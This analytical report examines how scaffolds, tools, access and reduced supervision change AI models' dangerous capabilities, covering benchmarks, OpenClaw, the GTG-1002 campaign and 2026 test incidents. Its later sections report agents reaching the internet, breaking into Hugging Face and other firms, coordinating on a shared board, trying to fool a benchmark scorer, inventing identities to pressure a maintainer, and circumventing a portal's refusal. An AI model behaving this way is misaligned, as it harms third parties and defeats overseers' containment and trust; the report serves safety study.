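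One of the five methods they tried was to fine-tune the model on its own successful runs, which changes the weights. The method that gained most did not. After each failure, the model rewrote its instructions for the task and tried again. The starting figure allowed one attempt, however, and the improved one allowed several. If every task had a 58% chance of success and attempts were independent, a second attempt alone would bring the rate to

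$$1 - 0.42^2 \approx 0.82.$$

Plain repetition helps less than this on real tasks, because they differ in difficulty, and rewriting the instructions did beat plain repetition in the experiment. Still, much of the 40% probably comes from extra tries. An attacker can keep trying on a copy of a program, but may not be able to on a login page that locks the account after a few mistakes. Wei and colleagues make the same distinction and recommend assessing the two situations separately.

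### Small and mixed effects

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no sign that companies' coding agents, despite the work put into them, beat the generic scaffolds that testers use. METR tests how well AI systems work on their own. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that the model completes half the time. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a scaffold that generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest.

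To judge whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly resampled its data and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though Codex was, if anything, slightly worse than Triframe. Less formal checks on several earlier models had not shown major improvements either.

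METR looked for ways the test might have been unfair to the commercial products. Claude Code still seemed to be improving when it ran out of tokens, so METR quadrupled its token budget, but the result barely changed. Companies build these agents for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered further help to a user who didn't exist. METR thinks some extra prompting might improve the agents moderately. The finding therefore applies to unattended work, and it doesn't rule out a modest advantage for the commercial products.

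*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports similar coding results. The share of tasks a given model solved differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and all but the largest gap were compatible with no difference. The amount of text the model processed per solved task varied by up to a factor of 40.

Results are less uniform outside coding. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. One scaffold was ReAct, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5.

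The larger figure needs some care. A software fault spoiled many of the Opus runs in the two planning scaffolds, and the 28 points leave those runs out. Counting them as failures brings the gap down to 14. If the fault tended to strike on harder questions, leaving them out flatters the planning scaffolds, and the true gap lies somewhere in between. ReAct also had a different set of tools from the other two, so the comparison mixes the effect of the scaffold with that of the tools. (That matters less here, because a later grant may well include both.)

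The small gap between scaffolds for GPT-5.5 may be mostly noise. The gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, so it can never be negative, and random error will produce one even if the scaffolds are equally good. If each score had an independent random error of three points, the expected gap would be about five points. Starace reports that the confidence intervals for GPT-5.5 narrowly exclude zero, but this is weak evidence of a real effect because the measure can't fall below zero.

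Excluding faulty runs, the most capable of the three Anthropic models gained the most from the planning scaffolds on the harder tasks. Before collecting the data, Starace had instead predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Davidson and colleagues had also noticed that larger models often benefit more from enhancements. GPT-5.5 is an exception, so the pattern may depend on the model family, but it isn't safe to assume that scaffolds will stop mattering as models improve.

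A new scaffold can also make a model perform worse. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several scaffolds and records accuracy and cost. On GAIA, replacing a general-purpose scaffold with a specialised one improved some models' results and worsened others'. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the specialised scaffold made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. In some cases, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

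Gundlach and colleagues say that these results depend on their choice of baseline, and that many of the scaffolds "would look comparatively amazing" against a baseline without tools. The choice of baseline probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. METR compared scaffolds that already let the model act, see the result and try again, and found little difference. The large gains on ARC-AGI-3 and in the hacking exercises came from replacing a harness that threw away the model's reasoning, cut off its history or misread its commands. If this explanation is right, once a model has been tested with a competent scaffold, later ones are less likely to produce unexpected gains, at least on the kinds of task the test includes.

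### Scores and danger thresholds

A rise in a benchmark score carries a model over a danger threshold only if the threshold lies between the old score and the new one, and usually nobody knows where it lies. The InterCode-CTF challenges come from a competition for high-school students, so a model that solves 93% of them may still be far from able to break into a defended company network. The rise from 51% to 93% may have happened entirely below the danger threshold. A small gain can also matter more than a large one. If a developer sets its threshold at 50% on some set of tasks, a scaffold that raises a model's score from 48% to 52% carries it over the threshold, while one that raises a score from 10% to 45% does not.

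Success rates also don't reflect cost. If one harness uses a fortieth as much text per solved task as another, an attacker with a fixed budget can attempt roughly forty times as many targets with it, even if the model's success rate is the same. Whether this crosses a threshold depends on whether the developer defined it by what the model can do once or by how much harm it could do in total.

All of these experiments took place in games, exercises and prepared tasks. Researchers varied the prompts, memory, software and number of attempts, but they did not give a model a company's credentials or a budget and measure how much more it could do. The figures are therefore fairly good evidence about the effects of tools and scaffolds, but they provide very little evidence about the effects of wider access or of removing human approval. They also come only from existing scaffolds, so Davidson and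 colleagues recommend a safety margin for enhancements that nobody has found yet.

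## Who adds tools and autonomy after release, and has that carried a model over a threshold?

The developer, business customers, individual users and criminals change a model's scaffold, access and supervision once it is on sale. The developer can see and reverse only part of what the others do.

### What each party can add

| Who | What they can add | What the developer can see | What the developer can withdraw |
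|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Tools, memory and looser safeguards in its own products | Most activity in those products | Anything it added |
| Firms that build on the model | Their own scaffold, tools, data and permissions | Requests to the model, but little of the system around it | The firm's access to the model |
| Users | Logins, files, plug-ins and standing approval | A good deal in its own products, less elsewhere | The user's account |
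| Attackers | Attack software, stolen passwords and deceptive prompts | Requests, which it must first recognise as an attack | Accounts and keys it has identified |
| Anyone, once the weights are public | All of the above, and further training | Usually nothing | Nothing |

Developers often hold back some tools and permissions at launch and decide later whether to add them. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse the web, run code and use a person's connected accounts. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company switched off the agent's memory, limited its terminal mostly to downloading images and certain datasets, and made it pause if the user navigated away while it was logged into something like a bank account. OpenAI said it might revisit each of these restrictions. Developers can also reduce autonomy after release. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak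 as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes using default settings to steer the company's cybersecurity customers away from giving its coding agent full access and towards an automatic review of risky actions.

When another firm builds on a model through a programming interface, the developer still runs the model and receives every request, but it may not know how the requests fit together or what they lead to. Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it can't reliably group its customers' separate requests into sessions. It also can't tell whether a person later reviews the results, or whether a financial trade that Claude orders takes place.

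An attacker can also pose as one of these firms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use the model, and spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with it. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from an ordinary customer. The developer can cancel the key once it notices the misuse, but the attacker keeps the scaffold and can connect it to another company's model.

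When the weights are public, the developer can't even do that. Someone who downloads them may retrain the model, but giving it tools or access later requires only a program that lets the unmodified model act.

### Do released models get more autonomy over time?

Anthropic's study of autonomy used records from Claude Code, where the company can follow a session from start to finish, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's API. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves, so several of the results are a model's estimates.

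The main measure was the length of a turn in Claude Code, which runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Turn length rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic reasoned that if new models explained the rise, turn length would have jumped whenever one came out. It suggests instead that experienced users had come to trust the tool and were giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself had improved.

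This test is informal. People may take weeks to adopt a new model and give it harder work, which would smooth out any jump. The longest turns also became shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, notes that they grew longer again with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. This rebound looks more like the effect of a model.

Still, if the rise was smooth, much of it happened between releases, while people were using the same weights. Two of Anthropic's explanations also count as later grants here, because users who trust the tool give it more autonomy, and a better product usually means a better scaffold. More ambitious tasks may not count, because they may only make fuller use of permissions the system already had.

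Users' settings give more direct evidence. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Some of this rise may come from people who disliked the agent giving up before session 750, rather than from a change of habit. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so the most experienced users were probably using newer models by the time they reached 750 sessions. Anthropic adds that manual approval is the default, so some people may just be changing the setting to suit their preferences.

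Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This approach is reasonable for code, which people can test and undo, but an interruption comes too late for an action that can't be reversed. Of the nearly one million tool calls in the sample, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

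On the programming interface, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, but only 67% did on the most complex, which include searching for unknown security flaws. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic thinks approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, people tend to stop approving each step on long tasks, where a scaffold also helps a model most.

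Autonomy could probably grow a good deal further without any new model. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, while even the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a time horizon measures how long a person would need. Anthropic calls the gap between what models could handle and what people let them do a "deployment overhang". Use has also kept growing, and a later Anthropic study of sessions up to April 2026 found that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week on it.

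### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source program that became popular in early 2026 and turns an existing model into a general-purpose personal agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that it can work with local files, shell commands, email, calendars, web services and other accounts. People have used such agents to control smart-home devices and trade shares. By May 2026, five months after the first version of the code appeared, more than 360,000 people had starred the project on the software-sharing site GitHub, making it the sixth most-starred project there. People can star a project without running it, so the number who run OpenClaw may be much smaller.

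OpenClaw's users choose which model it runs. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) examines the program with GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick. The last two came out in the first half of 2025, before OpenClaw existed, so their developers can't have tested them in it before release. Because both models have public weights, the developers also can't stop anyone from using them in OpenClaw now.

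OpenClaw can also extend itself by installing add-ons called skills from a marketplace or by rewriting its own code. The system may therefore add to the tools and access the user first granted it. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, its reachable capabilities include anything a marketplace skill would let it do. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) also warns that permissions may stay valid across sessions and that the agent may use them in operations the user did not expect.

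*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes protections that OpenClaw's developers have added, including lists of who may give the agent instructions and sandboxes for running tools. But the rules apply at several levels, with complicated priorities between them, and users might weaken the protections by mistake or because they find them inconvenient.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports incidents in which an attacker who obtained an access token could take over a victim's agent and run any code on the computer. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) collected over 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 security-tagged GitHub reports, and kept 162 posts and 180 reports as relevant. These numbers don't measure how often users are harmed, because people post about problems they notice and most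 posts are about something else.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) ran 205 test cases on six agents with several models, covering attack stages from reconnaissance to data theft. The tests examined what the agents did as well as whether the model refused. OpenClaw is good evidence that users grant broad permissions quickly, but much weaker evidence about danger thresholds, because an agent that leaks its owner's passwords may be no closer to the large-scale harm that developers' thresholds describe.

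### Different access for different customers

Developers also vary the safeguards on a single model by customer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, are one model with different safeguards. OpenAI runs Daybreak, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Its Daybreak Blue tier gives approved customers GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. These customers must pass identity checks and accept monitoring and limits on use, and OpenAI can enforce these terms by ending their access.

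Removing a filter extends what a system can do, but it may not change much. In OpenAI's test of how often its models complete requests for advanced offensive work, Sol completed 1.5% with the usual filters and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, a tier that removes filters, because the model itself still refused nearly all the rest. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further and offers in a stricter tier called Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. On this measure, retraining mattered far more than the later grant. But the test measures willingness, and Daybreak Blue is meant for defensive work, where the filters had been blocking legitimate requests.

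OpenAI planned to widen access to Astra in the same way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) limits advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then extends it to Daybreak Blue customers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would watch how the model performed with the first group before expanding access.

OpenAI had already judged Astra to be at Critical, its highest threshold, "with the right tools and access", so this plan can't carry the model over that threshold. OpenAI's published test results came from the Daybreak Blue configuration, which is less restricted than the public one. Testing the least restricted version that customers will get removes one source of surprise, though those customers can still add their own tools.

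Wider access can still increase the total risk. OpenAI's framework governs how capable a model is, not who can use it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. If the number of people with the less restricted version grows from a hundred to ten thousand, the chance that one of them is malicious or careless with a password goes up, even if the model's rating stays the same.

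### Has a later grant carried a model over a threshold?

Released models that did something alarming with new tools are easy to find, but alarming behavior alone does not establish that a model crossed a danger threshold. Three conditions seem reasonable for a documented crossing.

1. Before the grant, the developer or a competent tester published a judgement that the model was below a stated threshold.
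2. The weights stayed the same.
3. Later evidence put the model, with its new tools, access or autonomy, above the same threshold.

The first condition rules out models that nobody assessed, and the second rules out new models under a familiar name. The third requires evidence about the threshold itself, which a successful crime may or may not provide. (For a threshold on absolute capability, such a case would instead show that the original judgement was wrong.)

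#### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

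The group had built its own framework around Claude Code, which divided each attack into small technical jobs, passed them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results between sessions. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs. The operators claimed to work for security firms doing defensive testing, and each job looked legitimate by itself, so Claude helped with an attack that Anthropic had trained it to refuse.

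Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The attackers gave Claude a scaffold, tools and a great deal of autonomy without changing its weights.

The case still fails the first condition, because Anthropic did not say which version of Claude the group used or mention a threshold, so outsiders can't match the campaign to an earlier judgement. *From Scripts to Strategy*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for Anthropic, reported earlier results on a set of hacking challenges, in which Claude Opus 4 scored 31 out of 48 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25. But a score doesn't show whether a model is below a danger threshold. Anthropic's report on sabotage risk (2025)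 does include such a judgement for Opus 4, but it concerns the ability to do AI research, not hacking.

The second condition probably holds, because the attackers used Claude through Anthropic's own service and had no access to the weights. The third is doubtful, because there is no stated threshold to compare the attacks with. They would probably fall short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires either finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or carrying out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal. GTG-1002 relied on standard tools and on people's approval. Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its claims.

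We also don't know how much the framework added, since nobody has published a comparison with the same model in plain Claude Code. Some security researchers doubted the whole account. The AI Incident Database records complaints that Anthropic released no technical indicators that would let others confirm the attacks. It also records one critic's view that the report was "marketing guff".

Several kinds of attacker, from state services to individuals, now use similar arrangements, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anyone can download programs that supply much of the scaffold. In one operation against a software company's customers, AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic found these attackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but not the more capable Fable and Mythos.

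The report assesses how much faster, wider and deeper the attacks became with AI, not whether a particular model passed a particular threshold. It would be a natural place to look for a crossing, because Anthropic had released these models without the special safeguards it put on the more capable ones.

#### ChatGPT agent's "High" rating

ChatGPT agent may be a case of added tools carrying a model over a threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) says it combines two earlier products: Operator, which could click through websites, and deep research, which could search and summarise sources. OpenAI also added a terminal and connections to other applications. It then treated the agent as High for biological and chemical risk, the first of its products to get that rating, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said that the expanded tools and wider reach made the overall risk higher.

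OpenAI described its previous models as "on the cusp" of High, which implies that they were below the threshold, so they more or less meet the first condition. But the second condition fails because OpenAI changed the weights when it trained ChatGPT agent to use tools. OpenAI calls ChatGPT agent a new model in the same family as o3, an earlier reasoning model. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, an interview with the team, Edward Sun explains that they gave the model all the tools in a virtual machine, set it hard tasks and rewarded it for completing them. The model learned when to use each tool through this training.

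The third condition isn't clearly met either. OpenAI defined High as the ability to help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* concludes that the agent performed much like o3 and other earlier models on OpenAI's tests.

SecureBio, an outside tester that studies biological risks, found the agent roughly level with o3 on tasks that gained little from looking things up, and better on tasks that required finding and combining sources, where tools would be expected to help. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. If the agent had o3's average chance on each question, it would get four or more right about 5% of the time. The testers had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong,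 which favours the agent. The difference is suggestive, but the test was small and can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the training.

OpenAI justified its caution by arguing that recent improvements might each look minor but could together move a model across the threshold. The same could happen to a model whose weights stay fixed if a company added a browser one month and a terminal the next, and reviewed each addition only against the previous version.

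#### Has anyone looked?

Neither case meets all three conditions. GPT-5.6-Cyber doesn't either, because OpenAI changed its weights and still judged it to be below Critical. Astra reached Critical through further testing before release, and OpenAI had never declared it to be below that level. (Agents have also obtained more access than intended during evaluations, but those incidents raise different questions.)

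It is unclear whether anyone has searched systematically for a model that crossed a danger threshold after gaining new tools or access. Anthropic's investigators were looking for misuse, its autonomy researchers for patterns of use, and the people studying OpenClaw mainly for security flaws. The most direct test would be to take a model that a developer had judged to be below a threshold, give it the best tools and scaffolds now available, and repeat the original tests. METR's comparison of Claude Code with a generic scaffold used a similar method, but it measured the length of tasks the models could complete, not dangerous abilities.

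Testers may also miss an older model's crossing because of newer releases. If a developer releases a more capable model every few months, testers will usually concentrate on the newest one, which may reach the threshold before anyone has found the best scaffold for its predecessor. The older model could then cross the threshold later with little notice, particularly if its weights are public.

The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that added tools or autonomy have never carried a model over a danger threshold. It is stronger evidence that this has never led to a catastrophe, which would be hard to miss. But a model can gain a dangerous ability long before anyone uses it to cause severe harm.

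## What happened when agents under test had more access than intended?

Developers usually test dangerous abilities in a closed environment, and the safety of such a test depends on knowing what the agent can reach from inside. In 2026, several developers discovered that agents they had believed were closed off had reached the live internet during tests or training, and that some had broken into other organisations' systems. Most of these incidents happened during hacking tests in which the developers had switched off the usual safeguards to see the most their models could do, which made a mistake about access more dangerous than in an ordinary product.

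Unlike benchmark comparisons, the cases provide some evidence about what models do with access to real networks. They are poor experiments, though, because the extra access mostly arose by accident and nobody set up a comparison group.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented case began with ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. In July, OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox with no direct internet connection, but could install software from an internal package server that fetched approved packages for it.

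The package server gave the agents much more than that. They all shared it, so they could leave messages there for one another. It also had flaws, unknown to OpenAI, that let them reach the internet. There they found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one of these processes to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

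OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had only six days on site, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and allowed OpenAI to remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

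The agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

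This is a real example of a small grant of access leading to larger ones. Through the package server, the agents gained a message board and a route to the internet. Through the internet, they obtained credentials that gave them a way into Hugging Face. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, Hugging Face's systems were within the agents' reachable capabilities from the start, although OpenAI had not realised it.

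The message board also seems to have raised the agents' effective capability. METR found that together they achieved things they could not have achieved alone, partly because some were willing to risk failing their own task to gather information for the others. One Sol agent repeated an attack that a different agent had worked out, and another used a credential it had found on the board. It is unclear how far the agents would have got with internet access but no way to communicate.

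OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes on the package server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

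Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

The accidental access also affected the research model's weights. OpenAI trained the model while the message board and the internet route existed, and training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around access limits. Such behaviour became more common over at least one training run. Because this earlier access helped shape the model that later attacked Hugging Face, the incident does not isolate the effect of giving new access to an unchanged model.

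Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to a blog post by Philipp Dubach that draws on the company's timeline. Three days later it disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. OpenAI detected a problem on 19 July, when agents were attacking its internal systems in a separate series of events. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

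OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym and removed the package server from the research environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It has since extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, with alerts to staff at any hour. OpenAI estimates that this system would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

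### Tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest run was in April. All six used environments built by Irregular, the testing company that had earlier scored Claude on hacking challenges.

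Claude was not supposed to have internet access in these tests, and its instructions said it had none. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet. When Claude found real systems, it generally treated them as part of the exercise.

The three incidents involved different models:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It continued even after its written reasoning had identified the company as real.
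- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it had concluded that the target was real.

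Mythos 5 also tried to extend its own access. It needed an account to publish the package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It couldn't find a free number or obtain money for one, but it eventually found another email provider, so lacking a single permission didn't stop it.

Six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor estimate of how often Claude misuses an open connection. The total includes every run in which Claude *could* have obtained internet access, and many of those environments may have been properly closed. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of model alignment. That seems reasonable for most of what happened, since the instructions were false, but it is less convincing for the Opus runs that continued against a company Claude had recognised as real.

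Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. It plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its outside testers more rigorously. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, adds that the incidents led to a temporary halt in training and organisational changes.

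Meta and Google have since confirmed similar cases. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that a Meta model hacked another company after a testing partner's error gave it unintended internet access. Meta named the partner as Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the company's internal systems. According to Willison (2026), Google confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular.

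Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) includes Irregular's response to the first reports and adds that OpenAI's models were also affected. Irregular said that there had been no "sandbox escape" or sophisticated attack, and that no issues remained open. This is somewhat reassuring about the models, because none of them had to defeat a barrier to get online. It also means that the cases are not independent, because several developers used the same testing company and one kind of mistake could expose all of them. The four companies listed therefore don't represent four separate containment failures.

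### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent read non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Accounts differ on whether this was a test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that it happened during the evaluation of an unreleased model. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* calls it a training exercise, in which OpenAI was teaching models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak* reports in Turkish that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, referred to "internal training and evaluation". So OpenAI was still using the model internally, but the task was probably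 not a test of dangerous abilities.

In this case, the agent was evidently meant to have some web access, since it also read public information on three other government sites. The Medicare portal refused the agent's request, and the agent found a way around the restriction. The files contained aggregate statistics, and officials don't believe the agent saw anyone's personal medical information.

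OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September in an email to a general inbox. Kwon has since apologised. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, he agreed that the breach might never have become known without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

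Kwon told the same hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to tell New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. The episode suggests that detection is improving but that breaches have not stopped.

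The cases described here are probably a small part of the total. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, and it was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of records. The incidents may vary widely in seriousness, and a notification doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke in.

### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the closest thing to an experiment. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated computer networks in July. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It did not expect the agents to use the connection against real people.

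In 10 of the runs (about 8%), agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious sequence, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. It also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them to run malicious code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox.

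The average combines very different results from different models. Two of the actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Mythos 5, as broken down below.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had tested more copies of Mythos 5 and fewer of the other models, the overall figure would have been higher. The runs also weren't independent. Later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left behind, so a single run may have made several others worse. Agents at OpenAI also picked up material from earlier runs. Restarting an agent in a fresh sandbox may therefore not restore the same starting conditions if the agent can reach something an earlier one left behind.

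The 8% doesn't measure the effect of internet access, because AISI describes no comparison runs of the same models on the same tasks without it. A simulated internet with fictional people on it would be a better control than simply disconnecting the agents, since a disconnected agent can't contact a real maintainer whatever it tries. The simulation would show whether agents attempt the same things there. AISI also describes no runs with the classifiers switched on, which would show how much difference the classifiers make.

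It also doesn't show how often released products behave this way. Customers don't get these models in the configurations AISI used, and most don't ask for help with a difficult hacking exercise. Some of AISI's prompts also contained errors that led the agent to believe it could only succeed by going beyond the task. These errors can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, it is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

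AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access in its tests. It is also adding finer controls on what agents can reach, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that tasks are solvable. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says that a second independent tester disclosed further incidents on the same day AISI reported its own.

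### Dangerous access before release

In all these cases, a capable model gained harmful access before or outside any decision to release it. Testing can be dangerous, though people often think of it as the safe stage before release. A hacking test may give a developer's newest model a difficult goal and a great deal of time with its safeguards disabled, whereas a customer may get more tools but will usually have the filters on.

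OpenAI has some evidence that these differences matter. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the test. Still, an effect that large would mean the same weights can be much more dangerous in a laboratory than in a product.

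Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, and some had far more than OpenAI's products permit. One would expect this if an agent tries the intended route first and looks for others when that route fails.

The danger can grow even if the access stays the same, because a test environment that safely contained one model may be inadequate for a more capable one. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. In the notation $C(m, A)$, the testers kept $A$ roughly fixed and replaced $m$, which had much the same result as granting more access later.

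Like the cases after release, these incidents don't document a model crossing a danger threshold. The research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype, and its training had continued during the accidental access. Sol played a smaller part and had help from other agents' discoveries. The Anthropic incidents mostly required basic techniques, so they show that access can turn modest skill into real damage, but not that the skill exceeded any developer's threshold.

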